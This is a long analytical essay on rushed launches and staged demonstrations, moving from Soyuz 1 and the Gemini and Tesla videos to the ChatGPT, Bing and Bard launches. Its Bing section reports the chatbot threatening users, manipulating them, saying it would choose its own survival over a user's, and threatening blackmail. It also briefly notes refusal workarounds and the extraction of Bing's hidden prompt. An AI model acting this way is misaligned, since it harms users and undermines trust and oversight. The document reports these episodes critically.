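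To return to Earth, Komarov had to point the ship in the right direction before firing its main engine. The automatic system failed on the first attempt, and the manual controls failed on the second. On the third, he lined the ship up by eye against the Earth's horizon in daylight, used gyroscopes to hold it steady through the night side, and took manual control again when he returned to daylight. He had never trained for this procedure. The engine fired for 146 seconds, as planned. He sounds calm throughout the recordings that The Space Review quotes.

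A small braking parachute then slowed the capsule but could not pull the main parachute from its container. Instruments detected that the capsule was still falling too fast and released the backup parachute, which tangled with the braking parachute, still attached. The capsule hit the ground at about 144 kilometres an hour.

The official investigators blamed air pressure. When the lid came off the parachute container high above the ground, the pressure inside it dropped. The surrounding cabin air, still at sea-level pressure, squeezed the container's walls inwards and jammed the parachute. None of the uncrewed ships had revealed this defect. One blew up before landing, another never flew, and the third came down with a hole in its bottom that let out the cabin air, so there was no pressure to jam the parachute. Engineers had also dropped the system at least four times without trouble. The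 Space Review reports that the investigators put this down to chance.

Boris Chertok, another of the bureau's senior designers, later published a different explanation. He believed that factory technicians had baked the heat-resistant coating onto both ships without covers on the parachute containers, and that resin had made the inside walls rough and sticky. Siddiqi called this the more likely version in 2000 but was more guarded in his later account because workers at the factory denied it. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the investigators wanted a larger, cone-shaped container with polished walls, which would have helped in either case.

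Both explanations also apply to Soyuz 2, which had the same container and, if Chertok was right, the same resin. If Soyuz 1 had worked properly in orbit, four men would have come down in two ships with the same defect. Siddiqi considers it almost certain that all four would have died. "Probably" seems safer, because the design had passed those drop tests and Mishin believed for years that somebody had packed Komarov's parachute wrongly, a mistake that might not have affected the other ship. The broken solar panel on Soyuz 1 still probably saved the lives of the three men other than Komarov.

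### How much was political pressure to blame?

Some of the most damning stories about Soyuz 1 are also the least reliable. In one, engineers listed 203 faults before the launch, their superiors ignored the list, and Yuri Gagarin, the first man in space and Komarov's backup, tried to intervene. PBH Network's *Inside The Brutal Death Of Vladimir Komarov* traces the claims of hundreds of faults and ignored warnings to a 2011 book that historians describe as "rife with errors". The 101 anomalies are better documented, but officials were told about them openly at a formal meeting. The story that Komarov screamed in rage on the way down is also a legend, since the antenna he would have needed was in the lines of the parachute that never opened.

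The evidence for political pressure is good, but less dramatic. Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev, and Dmitry Ustinov, who oversaw the space programme for the party, both wanted a flight after two years without one. May Day was a week away, and Komarov publicly dedicated his mission to the fiftieth anniversary of the Revolution, due that autumn. Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* adds that Brezhnev was about to attend a summit of Communist leaders in Czechoslovakia, where he could have boasted of a success. Siddiqi writes only that there is "reason to believe" officials timed the flight for May Day. An uncrewed test would have counted for little on such an occasion, he points out, so the timing gave officials a reason to put a man on board as well as to hurry.

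It is harder to establish whether anyone ordered the designers to launch. Mishin said in a 1990 interview that he had never worked without bureaucrats shouting "Let's go, let's go!" at him. In the same interview he denied that deadlines had caused mistakes, saying that no supervisor would have approved a system he was unsure of. Both statements served Mishin's interests, since the first blamed his superiors and the second protected his engineers. Other participants have denied that Brezhnev or Ustinov pressed them explicitly, and Ustinov sounded anxious about the flight when Mishin telephoned him on 14 April. In the NASA history, Siddiqi argues that implicit pressure mattered more, because designers who heard their leaders complain about the lack of successes feared for their jobs.

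The rival explanation is that the engineers misjudged the risk. At least three senior men objected to the launch at various stages and were outvoted, but The Space Review notes that none of them thought the parachute might fail. The cosmonauts were also eager to fly. Smithsonian magazine cites notes by Mishin in which Komarov pressed for crewed flights as soon as possible, and Chertok heard the same impatience from Gagarin. They believed that a good pilot could cope with an unreliable ship, and Komarov did so in orbit, but he could do nothing about a jammed parachute.

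The engineers' ignorance of the defect does not excuse the people who set the schedule, because an uncrewed flight can reveal a fault that nobody suspects. A capsule returning intact from orbit would have exposed the container to the full pressure difference, and the parachute might well have jammed with nobody on board. The Space Review calls a fully successful automated flight before any crewed one a "basic and cardinal rule" of the early space race, though Korolev had already got away with breaking it on the second Voskhod flight. Misjudgement explains why so few people objected to skipping the extra flight, but the best available explanation for the hurry is pressure to produce a success. That pressure may also have contributed to the defect, if technicians left the covers off because the covers were not ready. When Chertok looked into this in the 1990s, however, nobody still alive could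 remember why they had been left off.

### Comparison with an AI launch

Like Mishin's bureau, an AI laboratory in a hurry may prefer an impressive demonstration to a dull test from which it would learn more. It can also draw the wrong conclusion from a test, as Mishin did from the third Soyuz, if the test differs from real use in a way that hides a fault. For example, a model that behaves well without internet access may not behave well with it. Researchers who want the world to see their model are in something like Feoktistov's position when he was offered a seat.

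In practical terms, an AI laboratory is mostly in an easier position than the Soviet programme was. Each Soyuz test used up a rocket and a ship, whereas testers can run a model thousands of times before release, so a laboratory has a weaker excuse for skipping a test. It can also withdraw a faulty model after release, whereas nobody could rescue Komarov once his parachute had jammed. However, a laboratory also has to win customers, which the Soviet programme did not.

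Another difference is that Komarov, an experienced test pilot, knew the flight was dangerous and wanted to make it, unlike the bystanders an AI model might harm.

Competitors in both fields also have to guess at each other's progress. Three American astronauts died in a fire during a launch-pad test in January 1967. After Komarov's death, NASA head James Webb asked whether the two countries could have saved lives if they had "known each other's hopes, aspirations and plans". Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership* records that the desire to compete still outweighed the desire to cooperate.

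## Staged demonstrations, from Engelbart in 1968 to Google's Gemini video in 2023

Voskhod 1 impressed the world partly because few people outside the Soviet programme knew how its designers had made room for three men. Anyone who demonstrates a technology has a similar advantage. A genuine demonstration proves that the technology worked at least once, but the audience usually cannot tell how many attempts failed, how much help the machine had, or how it would perform on a task somebody else chose.

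### A train crash in front of the cameras

In *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity* (1988), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished experiments from displays. Researchers run an experiment because they do not know how it will turn out, and specialists often argue afterwards about whether they ran it properly. Presenters rehearse a display until they are confident of the outcome, then perform it to convince outsiders. An audience that mistakes a display for an experiment will be too impressed by its success.

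Collins's main example was a public crash test in Britain. The Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in 48-tonne steel containers called flasks. Commercial Motor reports that Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, had claimed the industry would never test one in public. On 17 July 1984 the board placed a flask across a test track in Leicestershire and sent a 140-tonne locomotive and three carriages into it at 100 miles an hour. The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train* adds that the organisers timed the impact for the television news. The flask landed 55 metres away and lost at most about half a litre of water. Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, quote the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, as telling the cameras that if people doubted this, "they're not going to be convinced by anything".

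The engineers had good reason to expect success. The Central Electricity Generating Board's *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), a brochure and data pack for the guests, reports that they had crashed scale models and that the model flask had never leaked. They had also calculated that a train would hit the flask with only about half the peak force of the standard safety test, a nine-metre drop onto an unyielding surface. *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007) puts the measured figure at about 40 per cent. A locomotive crumples on impact, which reduces the force on the flask but also makes the crash look terrible. The crash that viewers saw was therefore much gentler than a test the flask had passed in March.

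Collins reported that Greenpeace's engineers objected that the locomotive had a soft nose, that the Central Electricity Generating Board had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon so that the wagon could not dig into the ground and hold the flask in place, and that hitting a bridge support would be worse. The board had disclosed that it removed the wheels. It had calculated that the wagon had little effect on the peak force, and that this locomotive at 90 miles an hour would hit as hard as a high-speed train at 125. Those calculations answer part of the criticism, but they don't cover bridges, other flasks or fire. Greenpeace UK's *Risks and Hazards Arising in the Transportation of Irradiated Fuel* (2006) later pointed out that another flask type in use had walls 90 millimetres thick, compared with about 280 for the type in the crash, and described a long fire as the greatest danger to both.

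Marshall implied that nuclear fuel transport was safe, but the crash supported only the narrower claim that one type of flask could survive one severe kind of collision. The crash was also partly an experiment. Instruments on the flask let the engineers check their predictions, and Tso and colleagues still thought the data useful two decades later. But Commercial Motor says the critics remained unconvinced, and a museum curator told Discover that the industry's earlier demonstrations, in which it burned and crashed flasks, had not reassured the public either.

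Collins contrasted the train with another crash that year, in which American officials flew an empty airliner by remote control into the California desert to show that a fuel additive would prevent fires. The plane burst into flames, and the additive's defenders argued that it had hit the ground the wrong way and that ordinary fuel would have burned worse. They were examining the test's conditions as specialists examine an experiment, which hardly anyone has reason to do when a display succeeds.

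### The demonstrator as an actor

A computer demonstration also relies on the audience's imagination. Wally Smith, who studies how people use computers, described it in 2009 as a "theatre of use", in which the demonstrator plays a user in an imaginary office or home and the audience sees what working with the product might be like. Smith drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of frames, people's shared understandings of what sort of activity is going on. Spectators may treat the same performance as a test of the machine, a story about the future or a show. A story about an unfinished product can still be useful, because people can say whether they would want the product, but it can mislead spectators who take it for a test.

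The French sociologist Claude Rosental followed demonstrators at work in Silicon Valley and at NASA. His book *The Demonstration Society* (2021) describes demonstrations as occasions for making alliances and deals as well as for entertaining or proving a point. That helps to explain why organisations put so much work into them. Wagner and Capucciati (1996), in *Demo or Die*, call a demonstration they designed at the software company SunSoft "primarily a marketing tool, not a product". It needed its own story and visual design. Preparing a demonstration leaves engineers less time to work on the product, though they may also find faults while rehearsing.

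### Engelbart's ninety minutes

On 9 December 1968 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, sat on a stage in San Francisco and used a computer some thirty miles away in Menlo Park. For ninety minutes he showed about a thousand computer specialists a mouse, links between documents, on-screen editing, and a way for two people to work on the same text while talking by video. Most of the audience had used computers only through punched cards or teletypes.

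Engelbart's system was real, and his group used it for its own daily work. For the demonstration, his colleague Bill English leased two microwave links to carry the pictures, had a special modem built to carry Engelbart's commands, and borrowed a projector powerful enough to fill a huge screen. English directed from the back of the hall, mixing pictures from several cameras and giving Engelbart cues through a headset. These arrangements didn't fake what the computer did, but they hid how much effort was needed to make the system work in that room.

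Engelbart implied that people who worked with information would soon work like this, but he had shown only that a trained team could do so on an expensive shared computer. The main obstacles to wider use were cost and training. Users had to learn dozens of commands, as well as the codes for a five-key pad whose keys they pressed in combinations. Apple did not bring the mouse to a mass market until 1984.

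The audience gave Engelbart a standing ovation, but little money followed. His funding shrank in the 1970s, and several of his team left for Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which developed many of the ideas further. He did get credit for inventing the mouse, and he deserved it because his group had built its first one by 1964, but the demonstration probably did more than the early date to secure that credit. The German company Telefunken had been offering its own mouse since October 1968, two months before the demonstration, and few people have heard of it.

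### Tesla's self-driving video

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of one of its cars driving from a house in Menlo Park to its headquarters in Palo Alto. A caption read, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Elon Musk, the chief executive, promoted the video with the words "Tesla drives itself".

Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, testified in 2022 about how the company made its video promoting self-driving. According to *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report published by KSL, the team chose the route in advance and mapped it in three dimensions. Drivers had to take control during test runs, and a car trying to park itself hit a fence. The video showed the car doing things that customers' cars could not, such as stopping at a red light. Elluswamy said that Tesla meant to portray "what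 was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy.

Mapping a route beforehand is a legitimate engineering practice that some driverless taxi companies use, but Tesla's customers had no such map in their cars. The video implied that a Tesla could drive itself. It showed only that a specially prepared car had completed one familiar route, after an undisclosed number of attempts. According to The Drive, Musk had told staff that the publicity would show what the car would be able to do in future, but the video's opening text was in the present tense.

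Unlike Engelbart's audience, a driver can be hurt by believing too much in a demonstration. Autopilot steers and brakes but needs somebody to watch the road, and the caption treated that person as a legal formality. Elluswamy was testifying in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla crashed in Mountain View in 2018 while Autopilot was on. Federal investigators blamed Huang's distraction, the limits of Autopilot, and Tesla's poor monitoring of drivers' attention. Fortune (2023) reports that phone data suggest he may have been playing a game. Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and nothing in the testimony shows that the video shaped Huang's behaviour. Tesla settled the case in 2024, so no jury decided the question.

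A 2019 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, provides better evidence that marketing affects trust. The institute gave drivers the names of several driver-assistance systems without saying who made them. Of those asked about the name "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other names. If a name can affect drivers' trust, a film of a car driving itself probably can too.

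### What viewers of the Gemini video saw

Google launched Gemini, its answer to OpenAI's GPT-4, on 6 December 2023. Ten months earlier, an error in the launch material for its chatbot Bard had embarrassed the company. In the video accompanying Gemini's launch, a person at a table draws, shuffles cups and makes gestures while a voice, apparently Gemini's, immediately comments on what is happening. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, recommended the video as the best way to understand what Gemini could do.

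Google confirmed to the BBC that its staff had typed the prompts and supplied still images from the footage, so Gemini had not received video or audio (*Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*). Readers can see how much help the model had from the example prompts in *How it's Made*, a post by the company's creative director, Chen (2023).

In one scene, a hand silently makes three shapes and the voice announces that this is rock, paper, scissors. In Chen's version, Gemini was given three stills together and the prompt "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." It interpreted the fist alone as somebody knocking on a door. In another scene, Gemini seems to invent a game in which the player points at countries on a map. Chen had typed in the rules and an example turn, with one wrong answer and one right one. For the cup trick, Chen told Gemini where the ball was, gave it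 a way to record the position and worked through two swaps before asking about a third. Chen admitted that Gemini sometimes got this wrong, especially when the person swapped two empty cups.

The video implied that Gemini could follow live events, recognize what mattered on its own and answer immediately. The prompts support the claim that it could reason about pictures a person had selected, often with a hint or a worked example, and that it sometimes failed. Much of the difference is that a system watching live has to notice which moments matter, whereas a person had already chosen them for Gemini.

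Google did disclose a good deal. An opening caption, which BGR quotes, mentioned "showing it a series of images", and a note with the video said that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. Chen's post appeared the same day. Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* quotes Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, as saying that the prompts and outputs were "real, shortened for brevity". A Google vice-president called the video "completely real" in an interview with Robison (2023), *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*. But some of the words Google cut were hints that had helped the model answer. A viewer who read the note would have concluded that Gemini was slower than it looked, but would not have guessed that it had received hints.

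An American advertising watchdog later opened an inquiry into the video. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) reports that Google agreed to remove it from search results but keep it viewable beside the post explaining how it was made. The watchdog did not rule on whether the video was misleading. By then Google had demonstrated something closer to what the video depicted. In May 2024 it showed Gemini on a phone, talking about what the camera could see, according to *Google shows off Gemini's conversational skills ahead of I/O* (2024).

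The Gemini video misled people about how much progress Google had made, but there is no sign that it made Google rush a release. The company launched a mid-sized Gemini model the day the video came out and held back the largest, Gemini Ultra, until February 2024, saying that Ultra needed more safety checks.

### Stages, kitchens and remote controls since 2024

Some companies have since explained their own staging, usually after something went wrong. In September 2025 Meta demonstrated its smart glasses live. A cook on stage asked the glasses' AI for a recipe, and it skipped ahead and would not go back. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, said afterwards that the spoken command had activated the AI in every pair of glasses in the building. Meta had routed that traffic to a development server reserved for the show, which became overloaded. The fault had not appeared in rehearsal because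 fewer people were wearing the glasses. Unusually, Meta's special arrangements had made the product look worse than it was.

The robot company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for Neo, a humanoid meant to do housework. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried it, a person wearing a headset controlled the robot in every task she saw. The company was open about this and said it needed the practice data. The demonstration was evidence that Neo's body could load a dishwasher, slowly, but it provided almost no evidence about whether its software could.

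Apple's case was closer to Tesla's. In June 2024 it demonstrated a version of its assistant Siri that could find answers in a user's messages and emails, and that autumn it advertised the feature with a new iPhone. In March 2025 it postponed the feature. Apple executives said that the demonstration had used working software, but that the software had not been reliable enough to release. These claims are compatible, because software that often fails can still work in a single demonstration.

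Regulators have limited power over such claims. The watchdog that dealt with Google relies on companies' cooperation. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Will Refer Genspark to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) reports that the watchdog referred Genspark, an AI-agent company, to the government after Genspark failed to answer questions about its advertising. Mathematical results are easier to check than any of these products, which is one reason laboratories like to showcase them.

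### Why a company might announce early

A company that shows a product long before it is ready has a commercial motive as well as a wish to impress. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analysed this motive in *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986). Suppose, in a simplified example that is not from the paper, that a customer needs software for the next 36 months and cannot switch after buying. The product on sale is worth $10 a month to her, or $360 in all. A better one, worth $15 a month, will arrive in T months. Waiting for it is worth $15 × (36 − T), which is more than $360 if T is less than 12.

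If a company truthfully announces that the better product will arrive in six months, the customer waits and gets $450 of value. The announcement helps her, and the rival loses a sale. If the company says six months but takes eighteen, she gets only $270 and would have done better to buy the rival's product at once. People in the industry use the term vaporware for products that are announced but arrive very late or not at all.

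In Farrell and Saloner's model, customers also care how many other people use the same product, as they would with a telephone network. Each customer who waits leaves the old product with fewer users, which makes it less attractive to the next customer. An announcement can therefore help a new product win a market where it would otherwise have failed. People may be worse off overall as a result, particularly those who own the old product. A rival that expects customers to wait may also decide not to enter the market.

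There is some evidence that this happens. David Dranove and Neil Gandal (2003) found that the early announcement of DIVX, a disc format competing with DVD, temporarily slowed sales of DVD players. Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao (2001) compared promised and actual dates for software and concluded that some firms announced too early on purpose, to discourage competitors. But announcing early can also hurt a company, because customers may stop buying its current product and rivals learn what to work on.

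The effect is probably weaker on chatbot subscribers, because they can switch services every month. It may be stronger on a business about to build its products around one company's model, or on an investor considering a smaller competitor.

### Sora, ten months before release

On 15 February 2024 OpenAI published clips made by Sora, a model that turns a written description into a video up to a minute long. It said the clips came straight from the model. At first, only outside safety testers and some artists and film-makers could use Sora. OpenAI said it was showing the work early to get their feedback and to let the public know what was coming. It released Sora to paying customers on 9 December.

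OpenAI used at least some of the interval for testing. According to the system card it published in December, outside testers in nine countries made more than 15,000 videos between September and December to look for weaknesses in the safeguards. At launch, OpenAI let only a small group of users upload pictures of real people because of the risk of faked videos. The clips had already earned it credit for a striking advance, so it had less reason to hurry the release for prestige. It continued to wait even after several competitors released video generators that summer.

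Safety was only one reason for the wait. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, said in October that the company still had to improve the model, deal with safety and impersonation, and find enough computing power. The version it released was much faster than the one in the preview. Without internal records, outsiders cannot tell how many of the ten months the testing required.

The preview also made Sora look more capable than it was. In March OpenAI promoted *Air Head*, a short film that the film-makers Shy Kids had made with Sora. Patrick Cederberg of Shy Kids later estimated that they had generated about 300 times as much footage as they used, and said they had corrected by hand some of what they kept. In November artists with early access briefly opened Sora to the public in protest, saying that OpenAI was using them as unpaid testers and for publicity.

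## ChatGPT, Bing and Bard: three launches in ten weeks

In mid-November 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and immediately told his staff to fast-track one of their own. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) attributes this account to four unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters published the article in June 2026, when the two companies were racing again, this time to list their shares, and both declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives.

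Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, did have a chatbot, but according to Singh's magazine profile *Anthropic*, the founders were keeping it from the public because they feared starting a race. If Altman thought Anthropic was about to launch, he made the same kind of mistake as the structural biologists who overestimated their rivals.

The evidence for what happened around the three launches ranges from public announcements to guesses about motive.

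| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, exact date unclear | Microsoft tests GPT-4 in Bing in India before a safety board has evaluated it | Sworn testimony; Microsoft has confirmed the test |
| Mid-November 2022 | Altman orders a chatbot fast-tracked | Unnamed sources |
| 23 November | A user complains that a Bing chatbot is abusive | Public forum post |
| 30 November | OpenAI releases ChatGPT without telling its outside directors | Public record for the release, sworn testimony for the rest |
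| December | Google's managers declare a "code red" | Press reports of internal discussions |
| January 2023 | Google plans faster reviews of AI products | Internal presentation seen by reporters |
| 6 February | Google announces Bard | Public record; the wish to pre-empt Microsoft is inferred |
| 7 February | Microsoft launches the new Bing | Public record |
| 8 February | Alphabet, Google's parent, loses about $100 billion in value | Market data; the share due to Bard's error is inferred |
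| 17 February | Microsoft limits the length of Bing chats | Public record |

### The decision to launch ChatGPT

Two earlier accounts largely agree with Reuters. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in February 2023 that OpenAI's staff had been preparing GPT-4, a much stronger model, for early 2023 when they received an unexpected order in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot within two weeks. According to Roose's unnamed sources, some executives worried that a rival would upstage them before GPT-4 was ready, and thought that feedback on an older model could help them improve the new one. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic in November 2023 that the rumours had been about Anthropic. Reuters adds that Altman gave the order himself as soon as he heard the rumours.

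The three reports may share sources, so they are weaker evidence than three independent reports would be. GeekWire's account, compiled from more than 200 documents in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, includes no written order. In the lawsuit, which came to trial in 2026, Musk, a co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its non-profit mission.

OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview" and offered it free, saying it wanted to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. People who had built it told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that they had regarded it as a polished version of old technology and were astonished by its reception. According to The Atlantic, employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. The bets are good evidence that OpenAI did not expect a triumph, but it could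 still have rushed to release ChatGPT before a competitor's product.

Money is a less likely reason for the November date because ChatGPT was free, but OpenAI did need revenue. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI executive, testified that the most-cited goal inside the company in 2022 was to earn $100 million. Altman had told employees that Microsoft wanted to see that figure before investing up to $10 billion more. A popular free product might have helped persuade Microsoft, though nobody has produced evidence that this determined the date.

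The hurry probably did little to reduce safety. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model, one of the GPT-3.5 series, early in 2022, and developers could already use closely related models. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to refuse many harmful requests. Users found ways around the refusals within days, and the chatbot stated falsehoods fluently, but Altman warned on 10 December that it would be a mistake to rely on it for anything important.

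### What the directors heard

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI and was responsible for keeping it to its mission. Two of the board's outside members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they had no advance notice of ChatGPT and learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. GeekWire quotes McCauley as calling it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner said she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge.

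Toner had told the Twitter story before, on a podcast (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which quotes Business Insider, gives a slightly different version, in which Toner first heard of the release because an OpenAI employee had asked another director whether the board knew about it. She may have heard about the question and then seen the screenshots. Altman was not the source of the news in either version.

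Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern. She must have meant the outside members, because Altman and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, were also directors. According to California Insider, Zilis told the court that there were many discussions in OpenAI's early years about how to avoid starting an arms race.

Altman answered, in one of the filings that GeekWire read, that ChatGPT was only a preview built on technology OpenAI already had. He said the directors had spent months discussing a chat product, but acknowledged that he had probably not emailed them about this release. He has a point, since boards do not usually approve every product and this one used a fairly weak model. But if the reports about Anthropic are right, he was also deciding to race a competitor. OpenAI's 2018 charter had warned that racing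 could leave too little time for safety precautions, so the outside directors had good reason to want a say in that decision.

All three witnesses had some stake in the dispute. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and Zilis has children with Musk. GeekWire also notes that the exhibits it read were a partial record, chosen to support Musk's case. However, Altman does not dispute the main fact. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman should have told the board.

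### Google's alarm and Bard's telescope

Google had built a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021, so its engineers learned little from ChatGPT about what was technically possible. They did learn that the public wanted a chatbot and would put up with its mistakes. Google had waited partly to protect its prestige. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told a staff meeting in December that the company had to move more conservatively than a start-up because its "reputational risk" was greater.

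The company's caution did not last. The New York Times reported later that month that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January the paper described an internal presentation in which Google planned more than 20 new AI products and a "green lane" to speed up fairness and ethics reviews, and said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. The presentation is the clearest evidence from these ten weeks that one company's launch led another to loosen its safety process, although it shows only what Google planned, not whether staff later skipped any checks.

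Google announced Bard on Monday 6 February, the day before Microsoft presented its chatbot. Google had already scheduled an event about search in Paris for that Wednesday. Judging by the dates, it probably announced Bard early to avoid coming second.

In an advertisement for Bard, a user asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. Bard answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers pointed out that the Very Large Telescope in Chile had done so in 2004. Webb had taken its own first picture of such a planet, and Bard seems to have confused that with the first ever taken. Google could have found the mistake with a quick search.

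News of the error spread on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8 per cent that day. The error was probably not the only cause, although newspapers blamed it for the whole $100 billion loss. Microsoft had shown its own product the day before, and the Paris event had disappointed people who were waiting for Google's reply. Investors may have been reacting more to doubts about Google's prospects in search than to a mistake about astronomy.

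Google did not open Bard to the public until 21 March, first in the United States and Britain. The announcement was therefore more hurried than the release, as one would expect if the company mainly wanted to be seen competing. But the release was also made under some pressure. In April the journalists Davey Alba and Julia Love reported that one employee testing Bard had called it a "pathological liar", and that another had received advice on scuba diving that could have led to serious injury or death. Two unnamed people told them that Jen Gennai, who led a team reviewing AI products, had overruled her staff's judgement that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch. The embarrassment over Bard was still recent when Google made its Gemini video that December.

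### Microsoft makes Google dance

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the Bing launch on 7 February that the race had started that day and that Microsoft would move fast. In an interview with The Verge, he called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said he hoped it would have to show it could dance. "I want people to know that we made them dance," he said.

Nadella also had a large financial incentive. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth about $2 billion in revenue. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft set a target of $92 billion in returns on its investment in OpenAI in planning documents from early 2023. In text messages that January, quoted by GeekWire, Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start selling ChatGPT subscriptions and advised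 that "sooner is best". Altman replied that the only real reason to rush was that OpenAI had run out of capacity. He later told Nadella that the company had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. The paid version went on sale on 1 February, after a delay for legal reasons.

The Bing demonstration also contained mistakes. A few days later the engineer Dmitri Brereton showed that Bing's summary of the clothing company Gap's financial results gave an operating margin that was not in the document. Bing had also listed faults in a vacuum cleaner that were not in the source it cited. Microsoft's shares did not fall by a comparable amount, even though a wrong number in a company's accounts can cost a reader money, unlike a wrong date for a photograph of a planet.

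### Threats, declarations of love and a limit of five questions

More than a million people joined the waiting list for the new Bing in two days, and Microsoft let them in gradually. Some early users soon published alarming conversations with the chatbot.

Roose talked to the chatbot for two hours on 14 February. It told him that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. He had been pushing it deliberately, at one point asking about its "shadow self". Other users did less to provoke it. When one asked when a film was showing, Bing insisted that the year was still 2022 and demanded an apology. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had published the chatbot's hidden instructions, asked what it knew about him. Bing searched the web, found what he had done and called him a threat to its integrity. It added that if it had to choose between his survival and its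 own, it would probably choose its own. The philosopher Seth Lazar recorded it threatening to blackmail and ruin him before the software deleted the message.

In an explanation published on 15 February, Microsoft said that sessions of fifteen or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to mirror the user's tone. A language model of this kind writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, so a chat that has become hostile or romantic makes another hostile or romantic reply more likely. As the chat gets longer, the company's instructions also make up a smaller share of the text. Web search played a part in von Hagen's case too, because it let Bing read about a named person and about itself, and use what it found against the user.

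On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions per chat and fifty a day. It said that most people found what they wanted within five questions and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had more than fifty messages. The reports of threats largely stopped. Four days later Microsoft raised the limits to six per chat and sixty a day, and it kept relaxing them over the following months.

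### What Microsoft knew beforehand

Microsoft had time to work with the model before the launch. Jordi Ribas, who ran Bing's engineering, wrote that OpenAI had shared it the previous summer, about half a year earlier. Microsoft had been testing chatbots under the name Sydney in India since late 2020, though with earlier models.

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that the company's chatbot Sydney was misbehaving. When the user threatened to report it, Sydney had replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you." The writer Gary Marcus drew attention to the post after Bing's chatbot launched in February. The post shows that a Microsoft chatbot had insulted a member of the public eleven weeks before that launch, and that the user had told the company in writing. It is unclear which model produced the reply, so the post does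 not prove that Microsoft had seen GPT-4 behave this way.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI staff had also urged Microsoft to go slowly, because the model might need more work before it stopped giving inaccurate or bizarre answers. Microsoft launched anyway. OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name on 14 March, with a system card describing its months of testing. Microsoft confirmed the same day that Bing had been running on GPT-4. Bing's users had therefore been talking to a version of the model for five weeks before OpenAI published its account of the risks.

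The most serious complaint concerns the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review models before release. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for highly capable AI, testified in 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the board had evaluated it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent and wanted safety processes that people followed reliably before the technology became more powerful. The same report lists the Indian deployment among the red flags that led OpenAI's board of directors to dismiss Altman for a few days in November 2023.

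Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. He also said that a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved the larger February launch. Microsoft has since confirmed that the tests did use GPT-4, according to Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site summarising a New Yorker investigation.

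Madhyamam Online also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, but that OpenAI's leaders did not learn of it at the time. Both statements can be true if Microsoft ignored the advice without telling anyone. McCauley heard about the test informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. He may not have known about it either, so he was not necessarily hiding it.

Even a full review might have missed the problem that led to Bing's outbursts. Toner said in her deposition that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. But the Indian tests had given the companies a chance to look for the problem, which the reviewers could not use because nobody had told them what Microsoft was running.

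### Can only the public find such faults?

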